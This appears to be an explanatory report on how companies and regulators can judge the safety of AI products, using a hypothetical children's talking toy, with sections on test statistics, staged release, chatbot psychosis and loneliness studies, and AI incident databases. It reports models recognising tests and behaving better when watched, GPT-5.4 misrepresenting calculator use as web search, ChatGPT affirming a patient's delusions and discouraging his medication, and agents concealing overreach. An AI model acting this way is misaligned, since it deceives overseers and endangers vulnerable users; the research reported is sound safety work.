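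The company can at least state how much it is assuming. Suppose the old version passed a test of 6 million conversations, which established the old limit with 95% confidence, and the engineers are 90% confident that the update has not made the toy more dangerous. Before any new tests, their confidence that the old limit still holds is about 0.90 × 0.95, or 86%. If they cannot justify the 90%, they should start counting test conversations again from zero.

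### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which complicates testing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and programming sessions, and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another.

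Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

| Developer | Scores, from older to newer models |
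|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

All three companies have since released stronger models, which probably recognise tests at least as well. The scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked directly, not how often it does so unprompted or whether it then acts differently. Li and colleagues also describe two flaws in the measurement. Every model they compared rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so part of the score reflects writing style. A model could also have hidden its ability by answering dishonestly.

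*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) provides separate evidence that models' recognition that they are being tested has already influenced tests of whether they behave as their developers intend. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt.

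More tests of the same kind would not show whether the toy's model is careful only when it recognises a tester. If it were, 6 million test conversations without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate in tests, but not on the rate when children use the toy at home. The company therefore needs either tests that the model cannot recognise or evidence that does not depend on its behaviour alone.

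### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can sometimes find signs that a model recognises a test in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Li and colleagues review several such studies. In one, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple detector that identified from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B whether the model was processing a test. Other researchers altered the activations linked to recognition and found that the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. This is stronger evidence that recognition affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

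Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The increase shows that the 0% rate could not be taken at face value. However, the 8% rate does not predict behaviour in everyday use, because the tests were deliberately tempting and the suppression was incomplete and may have had side effects.

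Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this. A toy company that rents a closed model would have to ask its supplier for the results.

### Replaying real conversations

Another remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count the undesirable answers. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all traditional tests.

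OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its forecasts with what happened after each release. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. For GPT-5.4, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues fixed forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, as they describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Across the releases they studied, they could compare replaying conversations with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half. Replaying predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

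For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, and they were closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

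OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If each of the toy's 2 million daily conversations contained ten replies, a fault just below that limit could occur almost 100 times a day. The method also needs past conversations to replay. A company launching its first toy has none, and one that has sold toys for a year would have to keep recordings of children. Public collections of chatbot conversations are a partial substitute, though few are likely to resemble a conversation with a four-year-old. Using 100,000 public conversations, OpenAI's forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using its own recent data.

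### Forecasting rare failures

A clean test contains more information than the rule of three uses. Two questions can both produce safe answers in a test even if one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in 10 million chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for every question in a test, then use the riskiest questions to predict the risk of harmful answers across a much larger number of questions. Engineers similarly use a few decades of river levels to predict the worst flood in a century.

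For each question with a probability *p* of a harmful answer, the researchers calculate a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with the probability. Among the riskiest questions, the highest expected score grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. When they used 900 questions to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts covered instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances.

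A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one bad conversation a day would be compatible with ten a day or three a month. Such a forecast is still far better than a clean result from 900 questions, which on its own could not rule out 300 failures in 90,000. The method assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source, so it can correct for a small test but not for an unrepresentative one.

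Estimating the risk of a single question can take thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they alter the model's activations to make it misbehave more often. They collect harmful answers from the altered version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose one answer in five from the altered version is harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely from the original. The original's failure rate is then 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than simple counting requires. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a company should test many phrasings of each question.

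### Releasing in stages

If a company cannot prove in advance that a product is safe enough for everyone, it can start with a few users and expand as evidence accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby call the statistical version of this approach "bootstrapping". At each stage, the company needs to be confident only that the product will be safe enough over the next period, given the number of units that will be in use.

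The table applies the idea to the example toy. Each stage lasts 30 days, and the company moves to the next only if it has found no bad conversations. Each limit comes from applying the rule of three to the conversations in the preceding stage only.

| Toys in use | Clean conversations beforehand | Upper limit on failure rate | Bad conversations a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 in tests | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
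| 1,000 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 |

The company never risks more than about two bad conversations a day in total, but the risk to each child is much higher in the first group than in the last. At the upper limit, a child in the first group would have a bad conversation every 50 days, and a child in the last group about every 270 years. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby defend bootstrapping when the company already has good reason to think the product is acceptably safe for the first users. Releasing the toy on the basis of 3,000 clean conversations alone would use the first 100 children as testers, so that reason would have to come from design choices, such as having a parent in the room during the first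 month.

Releasing an update in stages helps only if someone notices the failures. The users who tried GPT-4o's sycophantic update before its full release mostly liked it. OpenAI had more success with a later model for long-running tasks, which its own staff used first. After several incidents, the company paused internal use, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It reports that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

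The schedule in the table also takes three months to reach all 100,000 toys, while the provider replaces the model every month. Once the toys are in homes, the company could send each update to 1,000 of them for three days and then to 10,000 for another three. If it found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at full release would be 1 in 200,000 conversations, or ten bad conversations a day. Three more days without a failure across all the toys would lower the limit to one a day, and the company could rely on that figure until the next update at the latest.

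## What evidence should lead a regulator to act on an AI risk?

If a company runs 3,000 test conversations with its toy and finds no problems, it is still unproven whether the toy is safe or dangerous. A regulator who wants to restrict the toy needs a risk case, a structured argument that a risk is serious enough to call for action. A risk case has the same parts as a safety case but differs in who must do the persuading and how much evidence is enough.

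### Burden and standard of proof

If the evidence is inconclusive, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. In a safety case, the company carries it. For consumer goods already on sale, the authority usually does, so a talking toy would stay in the shops if a study of whether it causes anxiety were inconclusive.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Criminal courts demand near certainty because a wrongful conviction is so serious, while civil courts generally ask only what is more likely than not. A regulator can also vary the standard according to what it plans to do. Suppose a step costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *L* if the risk is real. The step is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the risk is real is high enough:

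p > C / L

Suppose a better study of the example toy will take a year. If the risk is real, a warning on the box would prevent £500,000 of harm during that year, and withdrawing the toy would prevent £4 million. The warning would cost £10,000 and the withdrawal £3 million. The warning is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the risk is real is above 2%, and the withdrawal only if it is above 75%. A regulator who puts the probability at 30% should require the warning and leave the toy on sale.

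A regulator needs less evidence to act when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, because failing to act could then do more damage. The same is true when better evidence would take a long time to arrive, since more people would be hurt in the meantime. If a decisive study would take only a month, waiting does little harm. A regulator also needs less evidence for a step it can reverse. A company can put a withdrawn toy back on sale, so a mistaken withdrawal does less damage than a mistaken permanent ban.

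Regulators don't have exact figures for childhood anxiety, so they can't use the formula to make the decision. But it does explain why two people can agree on the evidence about a chatbot and still disagree about whether to act.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Supporters of this view often ask about marginal risk, meaning how much risk AI adds beyond that of search engines and other existing technology.

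Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth.

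Casper and colleagues point out that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more research and who pays for it. It does not show that any particular request is insincere, and a regulator still has to judge the evidence on AI itself.

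Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on selling a product to children. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks, register advanced models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of information can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and the UK and US one each.

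Critics may object that paperwork is a burden and that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if the information persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. That is convincing for large developers, which already do much of this work, but less so for a small toy company that would need to hire someone to write the reports.

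The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Bommasani and many of the same colleagues have since called on governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor AI in use and protect independent researchers. They also acknowledge that tobacco companies exploited uncertainty. The main remaining disagreement is whether to impose substantive rules while evidence is limited.

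The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

Updates make it harder for a regulator to decide when to act, because evidence about an AI product can become outdated before anyone acts on it. The largest trial of chatbots and loneliness, published in March 2025, used GPT-4o. By October, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5. A regulator that waits for a conclusive study of the current model may never have one, so it needs to work out which findings are likely to apply to the next version.

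### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how well they can establish that a product causes harm, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | How the harm could happen | Many plausible harms never occur |
| Laboratory demonstration | The system behaves dangerously under certain conditions | Real users may never create those conditions |
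| Case reports | What happened to particular people who used the product | Nobody knows what would have happened without it |
| Usage data | How many users show signs of trouble | The trouble may have another cause |
| Population studies | Whether harm is more common among users | Users may have differed from other people beforehand |
| Randomised trials | Whether the product changes the average outcome | Most are too small and short to detect rare or slow harms |

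Ranking trials above case reports and large sets of records suits common harms better than rare ones. If a chatbot triggered a psychiatric emergency in 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 981 participants would have about a 91% chance of seeing no cases. Yet the same rate across 100 million users would mean 10,000 emergencies. For a harm this rare, a regulator has to rely on case reports and large sets of records, even though they are weaker evidence of cause.

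Chatbots may cause rare but severe psychological harm by worsening psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions. They may also make many people slightly lonelier or more dependent.

### Chatbots and psychosis

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to invent facts. Kirgis and colleagues ran simulated conversations in which some models supported delusions. Neither shows that a chatbot made a real person ill.

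The most detailed case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), comes from London. It describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who arrived at an emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been perfected. He had also been talking at length with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. The transcript shows that ChatGPT told him "You're not crazy" and suggested that he might be "a prototype for what's next". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice.

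The man had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, just before his symptoms began. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He stopped taking drugs, slept, received treatment and lost access to ChatGPT at around the same time, so his recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed.

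*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had improved little after six weeks of medication. He had begun spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have reinforced his delusions, but social withdrawal was also one of his symptoms, so the illness may have increased his chatbot use. Lawsuits over chatbots describe other cases with similar uncertainties. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish a cause.

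The London transcript is still strong evidence about the product because it shows that ChatGPT gave a patient in a psychiatric emergency advice that conflicted with his doctors'. A regulator can treat that advice as a fault without proving that it caused the psychosis.

#### How many people are affected?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first large-scale estimates of how many users show signs of mental health problems or emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.07% of users, which Shah and Morrin put at 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

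These numbers are estimates from automated detection, and OpenAI warns that some of the people it flags are false positives. When a condition is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. Suppose 0.01% of users are in crisis, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of all users, and roughly six in seven of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI's article gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how close the real detector is to this example.

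Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. Many people would have these symptoms even if they had never used a chatbot, and some of them use ChatGPT. To find out whether ChatGPT makes the symptoms worse, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or compare them with similar people who do not use it.

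In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They read the notes that mentioned AI in the records of patients diagnosed with psychosis, and judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of those whose records were searched.

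Chatbots seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and to bring on symptoms in only three who had been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients (18%) whose notes mentioned an ordinary use of AI, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness.

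This pattern could also arise because doctors ask more questions when a patient first becomes ill. The records include chatbot use only if somebody mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down, so the true number of cases may be much higher. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o, which was prone to flattery, but chatbot use and news coverage of "AI psychosis" were also growing then. The study did not compare these patients with similar patients who did not use chatbots, so it cannot show how much chatbots raise the risk.

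The 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of ChatGPT's users or messages. The consistency that Bergson and colleagues see between these figures therefore means little.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Loneliness is common enough to study in a trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

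The differences between these groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice finished about 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 than people who used text, and about 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on the chatbot. Personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points but lowered dependence by 0.06. The adjustment makes these comparisons less reliable, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can distort a randomised comparison. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

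The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. But Fang and colleagues did not randomise time spent talking. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a minimum, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk for longer. The preregistered research questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, concern the type of voice and conversation. The finding about heavy use is therefore better treated as a hypothesis for another trial than as proof of harm.

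The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot establish whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for loneliness than not using it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the season or the holidays could explain that.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial by Guingrich and Graziano in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against a large average effect over three weeks. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.

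Effects of that size are plausible. An earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that people were about 0.2 standard deviations less lonely after a session with a companion chatbot than before it, averaged over seven daily sessions. Loneliness also fell over the week, but it fell in the control group too, so the chatbot may not have caused that decline.

Studies of people who already use AI companions are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews a study that found more signs of distress in companion users' online writing, and another that found people with few friends were more likely to use a chatbot for company in the first place. Having few friends is a serious confounder because it can lower well-being whether or not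 someone uses a chatbot.

The evidence on chatbots and loneliness is mixed, and the average effect over a few weeks is probably small. Chatbots may still help some users and seriously harm others. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reached a similar view of AI companions and found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

### Which steps does this evidence justify?

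| Step | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Data request | Requiring large providers to share error rates and outcomes with the regulator | Collecting every user's conversations |
| Warning | Advice for people with a history of psychosis or mania, their families and their doctors | A general warning that chatbots cause loneliness |
| Design rule | Requiring chatbots not to affirm delusions or discourage prescribed medication | A daily time limit for all adults |
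| Withdrawal | Removing a particular version that repeatedly fails tests of this behaviour | Removing chatbots as a class |

A regulator needs the least evidence to request data, because a request places little burden on the provider and only the provider has the information. The data could also answer the question of cause. Providers often release a new model to some users before others. If they choose the first group at random, the release works like a trial with millions of participants, large enough to detect even rare emergencies. A regulator could ask the provider to compare signs of crisis in the two groups, as long as the provider measures them the same way in both. The comparison would show which version was safer, but not whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

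A warning about psychosis also requires little of providers, and doctors can act on it by asking new patients about chatbots. The design rule requires more, but the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence on cause, because transcripts and tests record the behaviour directly. Providers can also comply with it. In OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, its October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92%. OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of acceptable, but Kirgis and colleagues found a large improvement in GPT-5 over the same period. A rule would still need careful wording, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

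The case for a time limit depends on the finding about heavy use, which may have cause and effect reversed. Withdrawing all chatbots would deprive many people of a useful product on the basis of mixed evidence, and could itself cause distress. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites research on an online community of people with AI partners, some of whom grieved when a provider changed the model. Withdrawing one version does much less harm if the provider can restore an earlier one, as OpenAI did within about a day in April 2025.

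None of this evidence applies directly to the example toy. The participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had an average age of 40, and the youngest of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt was 17. Neither the MPs and peers who want to ban AI toys nor the toy companies can cite these studies as proof of whether the toys harm four-year-olds. A regulator could reasonably place more of the burden of proof on the company here, because young children cannot judge the risk for themselves and delaying the sale of a toy does little damage.

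### A severe risk with no past cases

For some risks, waiting for case reports would mean waiting for a catastrophe. The standard example is the risk that an AI model might help someone without expert training make a biological weapon. No one can run a trial of the whole process, so the evidence for the risk has to come from an explanation of how the harm could happen and from tests of what models can do.

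An update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) reports that three leading developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help. The developers accepted the burden of proof themselves and acted without first showing that the models were dangerous.

For a model to enable a novice to carry out an attack, it must give accurate instructions, and the novice must be able to follow them, obtain the materials and release the weapon. Tests of a model's knowledge address only the first of these steps. Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to assess how far practical barriers, such as obtaining materials, still stop people. The tests can also mislead, because a model may do well on multiple-choice questions without being much help in a laboratory, or do worse in a test than it would in real use.

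Sceptics object that this kind of case can justify anything. If a pandemic would cost £10 trillion, the formula above supports a £1 billion rule that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing one. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million when the event has never happened, so the conclusion depends on a guess. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, make a similar point about predictions of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, for which there are no past data. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies, such as banning a model because it might help to start a pandemic or releasing it because it might help to develop a vaccine.

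This objection succeeds against a case that consists only of a frightening story and a very large number, but it is weaker when people can test the steps of the case. For example, researchers could give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how well each group performs harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to cause the harm. If the model made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the case. A regulator should require such a test, or an explanation of why it is impossible, before imposing an expensive rule.

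The regulator should also state in advance how it would respond to each result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes risk assessment as including thresholds that call for specific action. For biological weapons, an inconclusive test might require filters on dangerous questions and an outside review, while evidence of substantial help to novices might block the model's release until the safeguards improve. The 2025 results fit the first response. They would not have justified a general ban on advanced models, which would have far greater drawbacks and rest on untested steps in the argument. Any restriction should also lapse after a fixed period unless the regulator renews it with new evidence. Otherwise, a rule against a harm that never occurs could last forever, with supporters crediting the rule and critics saying there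 was never any danger.

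## How can regulators map the AI threat landscape?

A risk case deals with one risk that somebody has already noticed. Regulators also have to find new risks and decide which deserve a full case. To do this, they need a threat landscape, an organised and regularly updated overview of the hazards and threats in a field. A toy's ability to give advice about medicines is a hazard, while a threat is a person or process that could cause the harm, such as a hacker or a faulty update.

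### Seven steps

The table shows how a UK regulator might map the example toy. OPSS is the Office for Product Safety and Standards.

| Step | Result for the example toy |
|---|---|
| 1. Set the scope | Talking toys for children aged three to eight, their remote models and stored memories, and websites that offer the same characters |
| 2. List the hazards | Dangerous advice, frightening or sexual conversation, emotional dependence, leaked recordings |
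| 3. Identify what could trigger them | A child's unexpected question, a model update, a supplier's change of model, a hacker |
| 4. Find who is exposed | 100,000 owners, especially children who use the toy alone, and visitors whose voices it records |
| 5. Estimate likelihood and severity | Dangerous advice: rare but possibly fatal. Dependence: likelihood unknown |
| 6. Assign each risk to a regulator | Physical safety: OPSS. Recordings: the Information Commissioner's Office. Dependence: unclear |
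| 7. Fix what will prompt revision | A new tool, a change of model, a serious injury, or a year since the last review |

The regulator has to set the scope of its map carefully, because it will not look for hazards outside that scope. A map that covered only physical toys would leave out a website where children can have the same conversations.

A regulator that considers only a product's users may miss other people exposed to harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, who used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images.

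When nobody knows how likely a harm is, the regulator should record its likelihood as "unknown". Recording it as "low" would make a lack of research look like evidence of safety.

### Lists of risks and attacks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good starting point for listing hazards. It collects risks from published lists, called frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The fourth has more than 1,700 risks, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

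The researchers sort these risks by cause and by subject. The first classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm arises before or after release. The second has seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported when this work was first released that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. A regulator that relied on one expert's list would probably have similar gaps.

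The repository does not show how often the risks in it cause harm. A risk may appear in 40 frameworks only because many researchers are interested in it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also surveys experts on which risks they expect to cause the most severe harm. Their answers are predictions, but they can help a regulator set priorities.

The repository's categories also overlap. Suppose the example toy tells a child that poisonous berries are good to eat. One official might file this under false information, another under lack of capability, and a third under overreliance on AI. If three regulators filed similar cases differently, none of them would see the pattern. They could avoid this by agreeing on one main category for each case and adding the others as labels.

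Regulators can use two US catalogues to map threats that involve an attacker. ATLAS, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, arranges attacks on AI systems by the attacker's aim at each stage and the technique used, and includes case studies. The taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), last revised in 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, hide instructions in text that the model reads, or extract private information. Extraction is a particular concern for the example toy, which stores what children say about their families.

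Neither catalogue is meant to measure how common each attack is. The yearly threat landscape from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, comes closer. The 2025 edition analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and described the main attackers, their methods and the sectors they targeted. A toy safety regulator could use it to judge whether criminals are becoming more interested in connected household devices.

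All three sources concentrate on deliberate attacks, which leaves out much of what can go wrong with the toy. In April 2025, for example, an ordinary update made ChatGPT flatter its users, with no attack involved. A product regulator therefore has to add routine updates and changes in suppliers or users to its list of threats.

### What incident databases contain

Regulators can consult databases of AI incidents to find out what has already happened. The largest is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It had about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026.

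The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor draws its entries from press reports. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event involving AI as an incident if it caused harm, a hazard if it plausibly could, or neither. The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

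"Hazard" has a broader meaning here than in product safety. Of the 17 newest entries in mid-September, eight were hazards, mostly warnings or appeals, including a speech by a UN official. Two entries recorded the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. The total is therefore a count of news events, many of which involved neither an injury nor a faulty product.

The AI Incident Database depends more on people. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group them into numbered incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton chose to search earlier coverage of the country. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Incidents can also be added late. One new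 entry, about an 11-year-old who encountered sexual and violent content on Character.AI, has an incident date of June 2024.

A few people can shape what an AI incident database contains. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to one such database.

Adding the databases together would count many events more than once. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the same incident may appear in several databases, or twice in one. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They removed events that had caused no harm, merged duplicates, and were left with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Their count is a much better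 estimate of reported incidents than the OECD's total, although language models did most of the sorting.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. There is also no agreed way to count a fault that recurs. If an update made 500 toys give the same dangerous advice, one database might record one incident and another 500. A regulator should record both numbers to track distinct faults and how many children each one reached.

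Smaller collections can provide more detail about a particular group or technology. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it concealed. Jiao and colleagues classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 cases, compared with 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. In 146 incidents, the main failure was that the design encouraged children to rely on the system too much or to treat it as a person.

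That ranking partly reflects what journalists can report. Making a fake nude image is a distinct event with a victim and often a police investigation, whereas a child's gradual dependence on a toy may never appear in the news. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their coders agreed only moderately on the causes of failure. Their figures are good evidence that sexualised images deserve attention, but do not show that dependence is rarer.

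### Does a low count mean little harm?

The UK has tried to use the OECD monitor to judge how much harm AI consumer products cause. The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services searched the monitor in mid-2024 for an update of the 2021 product safety study (OPSS, 2024). The monitor then had 11,536 entries, of which 167 (1.4%) were under consumer products. Only four of these came from the UK in more than six years.

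None of the UK entries was about the household devices that the study covered. Their subjects included shops that used facial recognition to spot suspected criminals, software that bought up popular toys for resale, and an AI program that created images of the most beautiful man and woman in Britain.

The monitor has since grown by about 53%, to 17,629 entries. If consumer products had kept the same share, they would now account for about 255 of them. But the OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, so the two totals may not be comparable.

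The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services concluded that the potential for harm was greater than the actual harm, while accepting that the true figure could be higher or lower than the records suggested. To judge between these possibilities, it helps to consider how a case gets into a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters:

- The harm must be detectable.
- Someone must recognise that AI was involved.
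- Someone must keep a record.
- The record must reach a person who reports it.
- The database must pick up the report.
- The case must fit the database's definition.

Suppose a child becomes afraid of the dark after weeks of hearing the example toy's stories. Her parents may think it is a normal phase. If they suspect the toy, they may have no recording and complain only to the shop. The case would then pass one or two filters and never reach the OECD.

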